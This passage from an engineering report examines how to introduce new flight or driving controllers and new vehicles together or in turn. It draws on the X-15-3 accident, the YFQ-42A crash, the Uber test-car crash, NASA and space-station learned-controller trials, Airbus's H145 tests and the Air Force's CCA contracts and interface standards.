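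### From the F-101 to the X-15

Engineers tested a prototype of the MH-96 in a limited series of flights on an F-101 jet fighter, which stood in for the X-15. They then connected the hardware to a ground simulator with a full-size working copy of the X-15's control system, including its cables, linkages and actuators. New faults appeared, several of which NASA attributes to differences between the two aircraft.

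The X-15's controls had much more lost motion than the F-101's, meaning one part could move further before the next followed. At high altitude the gain rose to its maximum. As the simulated aircraft descended, the tail became effective again and the gain should have fallen, but the slack absorbed small movements before they reached the tail, so the gain changer had no oscillation to detect. When a disturbance took up the slack, the system was already far above its critical gain, and the pilot's controls shook. The engineers slowed the servos, the small actuators that moved the main ones, and made the gain fall faster.

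The X-15's structure caused a different problem. On an earlier flight the standard damping system had set the horizontal tail vibrating, and the MH-96 used far higher gains than that system. So it needed a deep notch filter to remove signals at the frequency of the vibration. But the filter also delayed the signals it let through, and the delay caused sustained oscillations of its own. The engineers found an acceptable compromise only after lowering the whole range of gains.

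The X-15's tail could move at no more than 26 degrees a second, and this limit couldn't be removed. A command that swings the tail 10 degrees each way every 1.5 seconds would need a peak speed of about 42 degrees a second. The actuator falls behind, and its corrections come late enough to sustain the oscillation they should damp. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no control for roll. NASA reports that engineers recognised the speed problem early in development, and that on two flights the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll because pitch commands had used all the available control.

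The MH-96 nevertheless met every requirement in its performance specification during seven acceptance flights. In 65 flights it had only two persistent failures that affected its performance. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s for flight above the atmosphere and for re-entry. It also tolerated large errors in the aerodynamic data. When engineers changed the simulated aircraft until a pilot couldn't fly it unaided, the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling.

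That tolerance is attractive for a new host, whose aerodynamics nobody knows well, and engineers train learned controllers on randomised simulations for a similar reason. But the MH-96 could correct only for differences that a change of gain would fix, so it could not take the slack out of a linkage or make an actuator move faster.

### The last flight

A wingtip pod on the X-15-3 carried an experimental probe that was making its first high-altitude flight. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. One minute after the aircraft's release, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft for nearly three minutes.

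The noise pushed the MH-96's gains down. This would hardly have mattered in the atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also switched the reaction controls, which were small rockets, on and off according to the gain. It armed them at 90% of the scale and disarmed them at 60%, on the assumption that a low gain meant dense air. So for most of the time above the atmosphere, Adams's normal stick did not work the rockets, and Thompson and Welsh note that he had no indicator showing this.

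The nose drifted to the right. Adams switched to a second stick that worked the reaction controls directly, but he did not correct the drift. He had switched his attitude display out of its usual mode, and Barshi and colleagues think he was reading it as if he had not. He also left the MH-96 engaged, contrary to procedure. Ground controllers had seen erratic data and heard him report malfunction lights, but kept telling him he was in good shape. By about 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at nearly five times the speed of sound.

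About ten seconds into the spin, the system stopped damping yaw, the swing of the nose to left or right. A circuit that checked for broken gyroscopes had been set to treat any yaw rate above 20 degrees a second as a fault. The gyroscope was working, but the aircraft was turning faster than that, so the circuit shut off the damping when Adams needed it.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. By then, large commands and rapid rotation had hidden the signals that normally lowered the gain, and the gain was at its maximum. The tail began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees about every 1.5 seconds, moving as fast as it could. Pitch control used all of the tail's capacity, so Adams had no effective control of roll either. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up.

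### Was the adaptation to blame?

In 2008, Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 with its MH-96 controller. They modeled the electrical fault as the right tail surface suddenly losing 80% of its effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, dived and spun, and the adaptive gains could not save it. When they repeated the simulation with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft recovered. They concluded that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

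That conclusion is too strong. Thompson and Welsh say the noise mainly affected the gain changer, and they do not report a lasting 80% loss on one side of the tail. The model limits how far the actuators can move but not how fast, although their speed limit was central to the final oscillation. The real aircraft also recovered from its spin, while the simulated one did not. In 2010, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* and looked for its cause in the interaction between controller and aircraft. They proposed replacing the controller with another adaptive one that had scheduled gains and allowed for limits on actuator travel.

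Orr and Dennehy (2017), in the *Journal of Aircraft*, conclude instead that the fault lay in the filters that protected the structure from vibration, not in the adaptation. They say the engineers had designed these filters without allowing for the actuators' speed limit. This is consistent with the trouble with the notch filter on the simulator, because a filter that delays the signal reduces how much more delay the system can tolerate, and an actuator at its speed limit adds delay.

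The filter explanation accounts for the oscillation better because it includes the limit the tail had reached. But the gain changer was still partly at fault, because it was meant to reduce the gain before an oscillation could grow. Thompson and Welsh list several changes to the aircraft that would have prevented the loss, including faster actuators and separate surfaces for pitch and roll. They still say the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have worked despite such practical compromises.

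The accident had causes besides the oscillation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces how failures in the electrical supply, flight control and instruments affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. Barshi and colleagues judge that ground control could very likely have saved the aircraft by calling off the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

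A trained network with fixed weights has no gain changer, so it would not fail in quite this way. But it would have the same actuators and structural filters, and it could learn to give large, rapid commands if its simulator left out the actuators' speed limit.

### The YFQ-42A and its centre of gravity

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed combat aircraft that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed after its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Both the autopilot and the aircraft were new designs, so this crash is a closer example than the X-15-3 of pairing a new controller with a new host. Public accounts do not describe the autopilot as learned.

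An error in the autopilot's figure for the aircraft's centre of gravity or weight is a case of wrong host data. The centre of gravity is the point at which the aircraft would balance, and the autopilot needs it to work out how far to deflect the control surfaces. In a 3-tonne aircraft, for example, a 10-centimetre error has the same effect as an unexpected 150 kg weight two metres from the balance point. An error in weight also affects the speed at which the wings can support the aircraft. If the autopilot calculates either figure wrongly, it can respond correctly to every sensor reading and still give the wrong command.

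A learned controller might cope with such an error if it had trained on varied masses, as some of Astrobee's controllers had. But a controller that takes weight as an input may have learned to rely on it, and training on a range of true weights does not prepare it for a false one. An integrator can test this in simulation by deliberately giving the controller a wrong weight.

The miscalculation involved flight control, the software that keeps the aircraft flying. The Air Force separately buys mission autonomy, the software that decides what the aircraft should do. An error in weight and balance is not evidence against the mission autonomy software.

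### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own sensors and a developmental automated driving system to the host, a mass-produced Volvo XC90. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019.

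Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

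The system then waited for one second, because Uber's engineers had been worried about false alarms and had programmed a delay before any emergency response. During the delay, the system could check the danger or the human operator could take over. The car covered nearly 20 metres in that second. By then, even full braking could not have prevented the collision, and for that situation the engineers had specified only a warning sound and a gradual slowdown. The car, whose operator had been looking at her phone, hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

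The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber told the NTSB that the Volvo's radar and its own used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

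Both problems that had led Uber to switch the protection off were fixable. After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency, worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on during tests.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Automated cars generally use trained networks to recognise objects, so learned software may have contributed to the changing classifications. But engineers wrote the one-second delay and chose to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and the crash is much better evidence about those decisions than about learned software.

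### Comparing the three

| | X-15-3 | YFQ-42A | Uber test car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller** | Adaptive, by a written rule | New autopilot, not described as learned | Developmental driving system, probably part learned |
| **Host** | Experimental type, flying since 1959 | New aircraft | Mass-produced car |
| **Main cause where they met** | Actuator limits, with the other three kinds contributing | Wrong host data | A protection disabled to avoid disputed authority |

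In all three cases, the controller's commands depended on something about the host: how fast its tail could move, where it balanced, or whether its own brakes were available. Testing the controller alone would not have covered any of these.

The cases differ in how much the engineers already knew. Uber's engineers had chosen to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, so they would have learned nothing new about that from an STPA, though it would have shown them the missing protection and the one-second delay in the same control loop. The X-15's engineers knew that the tail could reach its speed limit, but the accident also involved an untested probe, a threshold for the reaction controls and a gyroscope check. A drawing of the whole loop is meant to show how such factors connect. An error in weight and balance is easier to look for, because engineers can weigh an aircraft on the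 ground and compare the result with the autopilot's figures.

Both fatal cases also relied on a person to step in when the automation failed. Adams had no indicator showing that his reaction controls were off. Uber's operator got an audible warning 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to brake. A human operator therefore belongs in the STPA diagram like any other controller, with a note of what they can see and how many seconds they have to act.

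## Choosing whether to introduce the controller and the host together or in turn

An STPA gives engineers a list of possible faults before the first flight. When something goes wrong, how long they take to find the cause depends partly on how many parts were new at the time. A buyer can control that number by choosing what to introduce first.

### Four routes

In the surrogate-first route, the team first installs the new controller in a well-understood vehicle that stands in for the intended one. Engineers did this with the MH-96, which they flew on an F-101 before the X-15.

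In a host-first programme, the new host starts out with a type of conventional controller that has a long record. Engineers still have to tune the controller, so it isn't fully proven on that host, but they can read it and predict what it will do.

A simulation-first team runs the new controller and the new host together in a simulator before operating them together in the real world. A joint introduction skips most of that preparation, so neither part gets a serious test until the two are tested together.

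| Route | Cost | Delay | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate-first | A proven vehicle, and an interface that the team may later have to rebuild | Months, or almost none while the builder finishes the host | The new host's dynamics, actuators and sensors, and conditions the surrogate can't reach |
| Host-first | A second controller, tuned for the host | The time needed to learn how the host behaves | The new controller, and any host behaviour that only its commands would provoke |
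| Simulation-first | A simulator, and the work of checking it | Usually short | Whatever the simulator leaves out |
| Joint | The least preparation, but the most at risk in each early test | None at first, perhaps a long one after an unexplained fault | Each part without the other |

The delay depends as much on when the host will be ready as on whether the controller and host are introduced together or in turn. A year of testing the controller on a surrogate adds no delay if the builder needs that year to finish the host, but it delays the project by a year if the host is already finished.

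A simulator is much easier to trust when the host has already flown. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The simulator joined many simple models, each identified from flight-test data at a particular flight condition. The simulated aircraft stayed within its limits while a safety filter adjusted the network's commands.

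### Working out which change caused a fault

A team might make ten flights with each combination of controller and host and count the flights with an anomaly, meaning something unexpected and possibly dangerous.

| | Proven host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| **Proven controller** | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **New controller** | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The new controller alone raises the anomaly rate from 0 to 0.1, and so does the new host alone. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 0.2. It is 0.5, so the excess that neither change explains alone is

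$$0.5 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.3$$

An integrator would look for the cause of that excess in the connection between the two parts. But ten flights is a small sample. If $p$ is the anomaly rate for a combination and $n$ the number of flights with it, the standard error of the excess is

$$\sqrt{\sum \frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0}{10}} \approx 0.21$$

A rough 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, is −0.1 to 0.7. It includes zero, so the team can't rule out that each new part merely brought its own faults. With 40 flights per combination, or 160 in total, and the same rates, the interval narrows to 0.1 to 0.5, which excludes zero.

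Even these intervals are a little too narrow, because the formula sets the proven pair's anomaly rate to zero after ten clean flights. A pair with an anomaly on one flight in four would still have ten clean flights about 6% of the time.

If a team flies only the new controller in the new host and sees five anomalies in ten flights, it has no baseline anomaly rate to subtract. The controller, the host or the connection between them might account for all five. A thousand more flights would give a more precise estimate of the combined rate, now 0.5 anomalies per flight, but would not show how much each cause contributed.

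Surrogate tests help, but they don't complete the table. From them, this team would learn that the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5 when the controller moved to the new host. But the rate might have been that high on the new host under any controller, and someone has to fly the host with a conventional one to find out. So it is worth fitting a conventional controller to the new host even if the surrogate tests went well.

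Few programmes will make 160 flights to settle the question, but engineers can sometimes find the cause of a single anomaly from a log that records the controller's commands separately from the host's responses. This is easier if they already know how the host normally responds.

### A neural network on NASA's F-15

In early 2006, NASA flew a neural-network controller on an F-15 fighter that it had heavily modified, including by adding control surfaces ahead of the wings. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes an adaptive network, whose weights changed during flight by a rule that engineers had written, rather than one learned in advance.

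A conventional controller worked out the basic commands and the network added corrections. Leaving out a damping term, the change in each weight $W$ was

$$\Delta W = -G\,U_{\text{err}}\,B\,\Delta t$$

where $U_{\text{err}}$ measures the error in the aircraft's response, $B$ is the input that the weight multiplies, $G$ sets the speed of adaptation, and $\Delta t$ is one eightieth of a second.

The network ran on its own research computer, while limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical computers. The engineers capped the network's weights and added dead zones, which are ranges of small error to which the network would not adapt. They set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they had seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. NASA planned to test the software on a ground bench first, then in a limited flight envelope.

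Software held the left half of the horizontal tail still, as if it had jammed, so that the network had something to correct. Pulling the stick back then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10.

Both pilots rated the healthy aircraft 2 or 3. With the simulated jam and no adaptation, Pilot A at first gave a 6 for closing in on the other aircraft and a 5 for holding position. Testing was interrupted before the pilot could try the same failure with the network on. On a later date, still without the network, Pilot A gave a 3 for both tasks, having learned to fly the damaged aircraft. If the session had continued as planned, the improvement from the pilot's practice might have been credited to the network. A programme that always flies the old controller first and the new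 one second has the same problem.

Turning the network on did not consistently improve the pilots' ratings. Pitch response was generally better, and in one case unwanted roll fell by about 30%. But Pilot B twice gave side-to-side tracking a 7, because the aircraft rocked from side to side as the pilot tried to steady it.

The engineers traced this by putting the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. One pitch weight had caused most of the odd roll response. A weight in the roll network could have restored normal roll, but it had hardly changed because the roll errors were inside its dead zone, a safeguard against over-adapting.

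That diagnosis depended on a good model of the host and a network of only 23 weights. InnoCube's network has about 11,000 weights, so changing them one at a time would probably explain very little.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes later flights in which the simulated failure made the aircraft less stable in pitch and the network improved the stability margin. These results don't carry over easily to a different airframe, though. Nguyen's *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation* explains that fast adaptation can cause rapid oscillations, which may excite structural vibrations that the designers' model leaves out. Those vibrations depend on the airframe, so a new airframe needs its own tests.

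### Trained agents on the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, the F-16 whose simulator appears above, provides clearer evidence about trained software on a known aircraft. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), the US defence research agency DARPA first invited eight companies to enter dogfighting agents in a knockout tournament. Developers in its Air Combat Evolution programme later uploaded an agent to the X-62A, which it controlled on multiple sorties against simulated adversaries.

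Simulated opponents make such a flight safer, but they also limit what it can show. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A lacks real-world sensors and has not faced uncooperative adversaries. Another programme, VENOM, plans to use F-16s in their normal operational configuration as test aircraft. The same paper predicts unprecedented autonomy in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed type to which the YFQ-42A belongs. Moving from the X-62A to ordinary F-16s and then to new uncrewed aircraft would be a large-scale surrogate-first approach, with a more demanding test at each step.

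The X-62A has also carried a safety filter that can override unsafe commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points during flights in September 2024, including attempts by the pilot to break the limits. Because a human pilot flew those tests, they are evidence about the filter and the aircraft, but not direct evidence of how the filter would perform with a trained agent.

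### Reinforcement learning on the space station

On Astrobee, the free-flying robot on the space station, the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced only the function that calculates force and torque. It left the robot's navigation software and the software that drives its fans unchanged (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*).

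The team tested the controller in two simulators and on the granite table before the flight on 27 May 2025. In simulation and on the table, the controller tended to drift sideways and rotate away from the intended orientation. Its rotation error was significant in the simulated space station, where NASA's standard controller had little rotation error. Both controllers ran on the same simulated robot, so the team could attribute the difference to the new controller.

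In about seven minutes on the station, the robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and made two attempts to dock. The first attempt failed. On-board software detected a position error larger than the team had allowed and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded even though the ground had lost the signal.

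The team suspects that the robot misjudged its position because the station was moving, but can't confirm this from the data. One anomaly in eight manoeuvres went unexplained even though the robot was familiar, only one function had been replaced and there was a full video. With a new robot, there would have been more possible causes and no trusted controller to take over.

The learned controller also performed worse than the standard one in orbit, though it met the robot's criteria for success. The standard controller's results came from an idealised simulation, so the exact difference is unknown.

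### How new was InnoCube?

The InnoCube satellite had already spent nine months in orbit when its learned controller first took over, so the host and the controller were not new at the same time. The satellite was a new design, with an experimental wireless data bus in place of its internal wiring and an experimental battery in its walls.

Djebko and colleagues say that their project began after the design of the InnoCube satellite was complete, so they fitted the controller to a finished machine. The satellite's conventional controller was already in use, and the operators had recalibrated the gyroscopes and measured the satellite's magnetism from telemetry. This order was deliberate, as the University of Würzburg (2024) had already announced plans to upload the learned controller once the satellite was in orbit. InnoCube is therefore a host-first case, in which the host was still new but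 had operated long enough for some of its faults to be found.

The simulator did not account for all of the reaction wheels' behavior. After being switched on, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the delay varied at random. The wheels were also unreliable at low speed. On 8 December 2025, the controller commanded a positive torque from one wheel, and twice in a row the wheel did nothing for several seconds and then jumped. The telemetry recorded the commanded torque and the wheel's speed separately, so the team could see that the wheel was at fault. The controller reached its target once the wheel recovered.

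On 17 December, the satellite repeated one turn six times under the learned controller, after an initial manoeuvre from a different starting position. By the team's measure, it settled within one degree after an average of 69 seconds, compared with 37 seconds in the matching simulation. The controller coped with wheel behaviour absent from its training, but the simulation underestimated the settling time by nearly half.

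The conventional controller reached one-degree accuracy in only three of its seven manoeuvres. Its designers had needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees for their most demanding task and hadn't tried for more, so this result is weaker evidence for learning than it seems.

A monitor could shut down the learned controller at any time and leave the InnoCube satellite idle. This was safe because the satellite collects more solar power than it uses, even while tumbling. An aircraft has no comparable safe state, which limits how far this result generalizes.

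### Airbus's autonomous helicopter

Airbus is applying the surrogate-first route to a much larger machine, the U145, a planned uncrewed version of its H145 helicopter. Airbus (2026) expects the U145 to enter service at the beginning of the next decade. The H145 fleet has flown more than 8.5 million hours, according to AVweb's *Airbus Announces Uncrewed H145 Variant*.

On 30 November 2026, Airbus began testing a modified H145 at Donauwörth in Germany, with a safety pilot and a flight test engineer aboard. UA.News' *Airbus begins autonomous H145 tests in Germany* reports that the crew collects sensor data and checks how the helicopter detects and avoids obstacles. The tests cover the core flight autonomy that the U145 will share with its American sister aircraft, the MQ-72C. Airbus is testing the MQ-72C's mission system separately, in Texas. This keeps flight control and mission autonomy separate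 and lets both teams work at the same time.

El Español's *Airbus inicia la campaña de pruebas en vuelo de su sistema* (2026) quotes programme head Constance Pinsdorf as saying the main motivation was to create an autonomous aircraft from an existing platform. Airbus says this approach significantly reduces development risk. That is plausible, but Airbus is the manufacturer and was only starting flight tests when it made the claim.

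It is unclear whether any part of the system is learned. Pinsdorf associates artificial intelligence with mission systems that Airbus will develop later, which suggests that the core flight autonomy may be conventional. AviationPros' *Airbus Debuts Uncrewed U145 Aircraft at ILA Berlin Airshow* lists "artificial intelligence enabling full autonomy" among the U145's features but does not specify what, if anything, engineers trained.

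A standard H145 flew in Texas in June 2025 using Hivemind, software from Shield AI. FlightGlobal's *Airbus completes first autonomous H145 flight using Shield AI’s Hivemind* calls it an artificial intelligence agent and reports that it also flew an F-16 against human pilots. Shield AI says the agent developed new tactics in those trials. This makes a learned component more likely in the Texas aircraft, but it doesn't establish that the version on the helicopter contained one. The Donauwörth trials are good evidence about how to order the work, but not yet about learned control.

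Moving from the present tests to the U145 is still a large step. AVweb reports that the U145 will have no physical cockpit and will gain a nose door and a cargo floor. These changes could alter its balance and aerodynamics, and they remove the safety pilot used in the present tests. Airbus could separate the risk of changing the airframe from the risk of removing the pilot by first flying an ordinary H145 with nobody aboard.

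The company planned a similar separation on PioneerLab, another experimental H145. According to FlightGlobal's *PioneerLab progresses as Airbus Helicopters eyes hybrid future*, it would test autonomous flight controls until mid-2025, then install a new hybrid-electric powertrain and fly with it in 2026.

### When joint introduction makes sense

Some hosts, such as rockets and fighters that are unstable by design, can't operate without automatic control. A conventional controller may still be good enough to test them before the learned controller is added, using gentle manoeuvres in a small part of the envelope. If no conventional controller can manage even that, the host's first flight has to use the learned controller, though a surrogate may be able to imitate part of the problem, as NASA's F-15 did when software made it less stable. A host that depends completely on its controller is also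 the least likely to survive a controller failure, so the team needs much stronger evidence from simulation and ground tests before the first flight.

A second argument is that surrogates can't reach the full envelope. An F-101 can't leave the atmosphere, and a helicopter with a pilot aboard can't show what happens without one. The problem is worse with learned controllers, because moving to the new host may require retraining, and the surrogate's results are then weak evidence about the new weights. Surrogate tests still cover much of the rest, including units, timing, the hand-over to a fallback controller and the team's ability to read its own logs. Skipping the surrogate is reasonable if its envelope barely overlaps with the host's and the team can check those items on the ground. Otherwise, the surrogate's limits are a reason to test further on the new host, starting at low speeds and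 loads.

Delay can also be expensive, and sometimes people die because of it, if the machine would replace something more dangerous. But introducing the controller and the host in turn need not be slower. Singsit (2025) reports that Shield AI said it used the H145 as a test aircraft to keep to the schedule and reduce cost and technical risk. InnoCube could continue its other experiments during the nine months before the learned controller took over. Introducing both together saves time only if the host is ready, a surrogate would take months to arrange, and the team can diagnose faults quickly without one. The last condition is the hardest to meet, as the unexplained docking failure on Astrobee suggests.

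The best argument for joint introduction is that a team can afford to lose an uncrewed prototype. Suppose that a crash would cost $30 million, including the interruption to the programme, and that surrogate tests would cost $3 million, including the delay. If only money matters, joint introduction is better as long as it adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of a crash. But it is hard to know whether the added risk is that small. In the example with ten flights per combination, the excess anomaly rate could have been anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, and a team planning its first flight has even less data.

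The calculation also assumes that a crash can't hurt anyone. That requires a test range with no crew or bystanders within the machine's reach, and a reliable way to stop the machine before it leaves the range. A spare prototype helps too, since losing the only one may end the programme. If these conditions hold, a team can reasonably fly both new parts together, as long as it records commands and responses separately. It should still fit a conventional controller if one can fly the host, so that after an anomaly the engineers can repeat the manoeuvre with the host as the only new part.

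## Buying the controller and the host

A buyer can purchase the controller and the host from one firm or two, whether it introduces them together or one at a time. The choice of contract matters most after something goes wrong, because it determines who owns the description of how the parts connect, who pays if they don't fit, and who can stop the work.

### Three ways to buy

The learned controller in the driverless port truck described earlier was trained on brakes with a delay of 0.1 seconds, but the real brakes had a delay of 0.5 seconds. The truck and the controller may both have met their specifications, but somebody still has to pay for retraining the controller and for the trucks that stand idle in the meantime.

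If the port buys the whole truck from one supplier, that supplier owns the interface, which is the agreed set of commands, units, timing and physical responses that connect the parts. The supplier pays for the retraining if the contract has a fixed price, and the port pays if the contract reimburses the supplier's costs. Either way, the port will find it hard to change the controller later because only the supplier knows the interface.

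A prime contractor also sells the port a working truck, but buys the controller from a specialist. The contractor is responsible to the port for the mismatch, and can recover the money from the specialist only if their subcontract stated the brake delay. The port has one firm to hold responsible, and pays that firm extra for carrying the risk. But the port hears about faults only through a company that has a reason to play them down.

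With separate contracts, the port is the integrator. It owns the interface and can replace either part, but it also pays for anything neither specification covers. Uber was in much the same position when it fitted its own driving system to a Volvo and had to decide what to do about the two sets of brake commands.

| | One supplier | Prime contractor | Separate contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owns the interface** | The supplier | The prime, unless the buyer purchases the rights | The buyer |
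| **Pays for a mismatch** | The supplier, if the price is fixed | The prime at first, then perhaps the specialist | The buyer, unless one part breaches the interface document |
| **Can stop the work** | The supplier, or the buyer by ending the whole purchase | The prime, or the buyer by ending the whole purchase | The buyer, one contract at a time |

Stopping only one contract is of limited use. If the port suspends the controller contract, the truck builder will keep delivering trucks and sending invoices.

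### The Air Force's uncrewed fighters

The largest current example of separate contracts is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. It covers uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany crewed fighters and carry out a pilot's general instructions. The YFQ-42A, which crashed in April 2026, is one of its two designs.

In April 2024 the U.S. Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build and test prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*, it scheduled the production decision for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026).

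The Air Force bought the mission autonomy separately from the aircraft and kept that competition largely secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reports that officials said in July 2024 that five companies were working on it, but wouldn't name them. On 12 February 2026 the Air Force confirmed that two of them were Collins Aerospace, paired with General Atomics, and Shield AI, paired with Anduril. That month Collins' software, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands. Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind on 24 February.

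The production decision came on 17 June 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's list of announcements. Both aircraft makers won contracts. Together they are to build at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and the Air Force eventually wants about 1,000.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes six-year software contracts with a pool of six vendors: Anduril, Collins, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. The Air Force can buy a licence from any of them during that time. It is also paying Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to speed up their work over six months, and will then hold a second six-month round. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

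A vendor gets its full licence fee only if its software meets operators' needs, judged partly by their feedback and by performance in combat. This gives vendors a good reason to listen to pilots. But a vendor could also miss out on the full fee because of a mismatch that the aircraft caused, since a pilot who sees a clumsy interception can't tell whether Sidekick chose a bad path or the aircraft followed a good one badly.

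The Air Force did not say in its February or June announcements how much of this software was trained rather than written by hand, so CCA is weak evidence about learned controllers. It is still good evidence about how to divide a purchase between two new parts.

### What the interface standard fixes

The Air Force can treat mission software as replaceable because it owns the interface, a standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Every vendor must comply with it continuously. In slides on the standard, the U.S. Air Force makes the aircraft maker responsible for building a vehicle that performs the primary flight functions, and the mission autonomy provider responsible for building the software for tactics and missions. A-GRA defines the interfaces between the two. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*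 announced the publication of A-GRA and a companion standard for mission systems. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) notes that both standards keep mission software separate from safety-critical flight systems.

That separation helps safety because a new version of the mission software shouldn't alter the code that keeps the aircraft in the air. It also makes it easier to tell who is responsible for some faults. The autopilot's error over weight and balance, for instance, was the aircraft maker's responsibility, and the YFQ-42A was flying again with a software fix after about six weeks.

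A shared interface also saves work. Connecting $h$ hosts to $c$ controllers takes $hc$ connections if each pair needs its own, but only $h + c$ if each product connects once to a shared standard. For two aircraft and six vendors, the number falls from 12 to 8, and the saving grows as the Air Force adds aircraft.

Two products can each comply with a standard yet behave badly together, so there are still 12 pairs of controller and aircraft to test, or 6 with only the three vendors now being paid to work faster. If all six vendors released a new version every month, the Air Force would have 144 combinations of version and aircraft to consider in a year.

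Suppose that mission software trained on an aircraft that can bank to 60 degrees, and the Air Force moves it to one that can bank only to 45. In a level turn at speed $v$ and bank angle $\phi$, the radius is

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres a second, the first aircraft turns in a radius of about 2.4 km and the second in about 4.1 km. The command to turn left through 90 degrees is valid on both, and both obey it. But the second aircraft travels 1.7 km further forward before it has completed the turn, perhaps into airspace that the software meant to avoid.

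A standard can reduce this problem by requiring each aircraft to report its bank limit. A conventional planning program could put the reported figure into the formula. A trained network would need to have been trained on a range of limits and to have learned to use the figure. Nobody can check that from the message format.

A standard can set a deadline for delivering a message, but the delay that matters is between the software's decision and the aircraft's movement, and part of that delay depends on the engine and control surfaces. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 200 metres a second each, an extra delay of 0.3 seconds brings them 120 metres closer.

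Fault behaviour is harder still to standardise. If the mission software stops sending commands, one type of aircraft might circle and another might head for home. Either is reasonable for an aircraft on its own, but circling could be dangerous in a formation. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that the Air Force engaged Merlin Labs, an autonomy company, to contribute ways for aircraft to detect faults and recover from them. A standard can require every aircraft to have a fault response, but the safety of that response has to be tested for each pairing of software and aircraft.

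The people who write interface standards acknowledge their limits. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *OAM Brochure* describes Open Mission Systems, an older relative of A-GRA, as covering interfaces and data exchange, and adds that it is "not an implementation specification". On the original integration readiness scale, compliance with a standard of this type is evidence for levels up to about 6, but it can't establish level 8, which requires a demonstration of the whole system.

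### Is it worth being the integrator?

The Air Force claims that buying software separately from the aircraft will make vendors compete, let it replace software that disappoints, and deliver both sooner. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs its fighter purchases, says testing A-GRA with several partners proves the service is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

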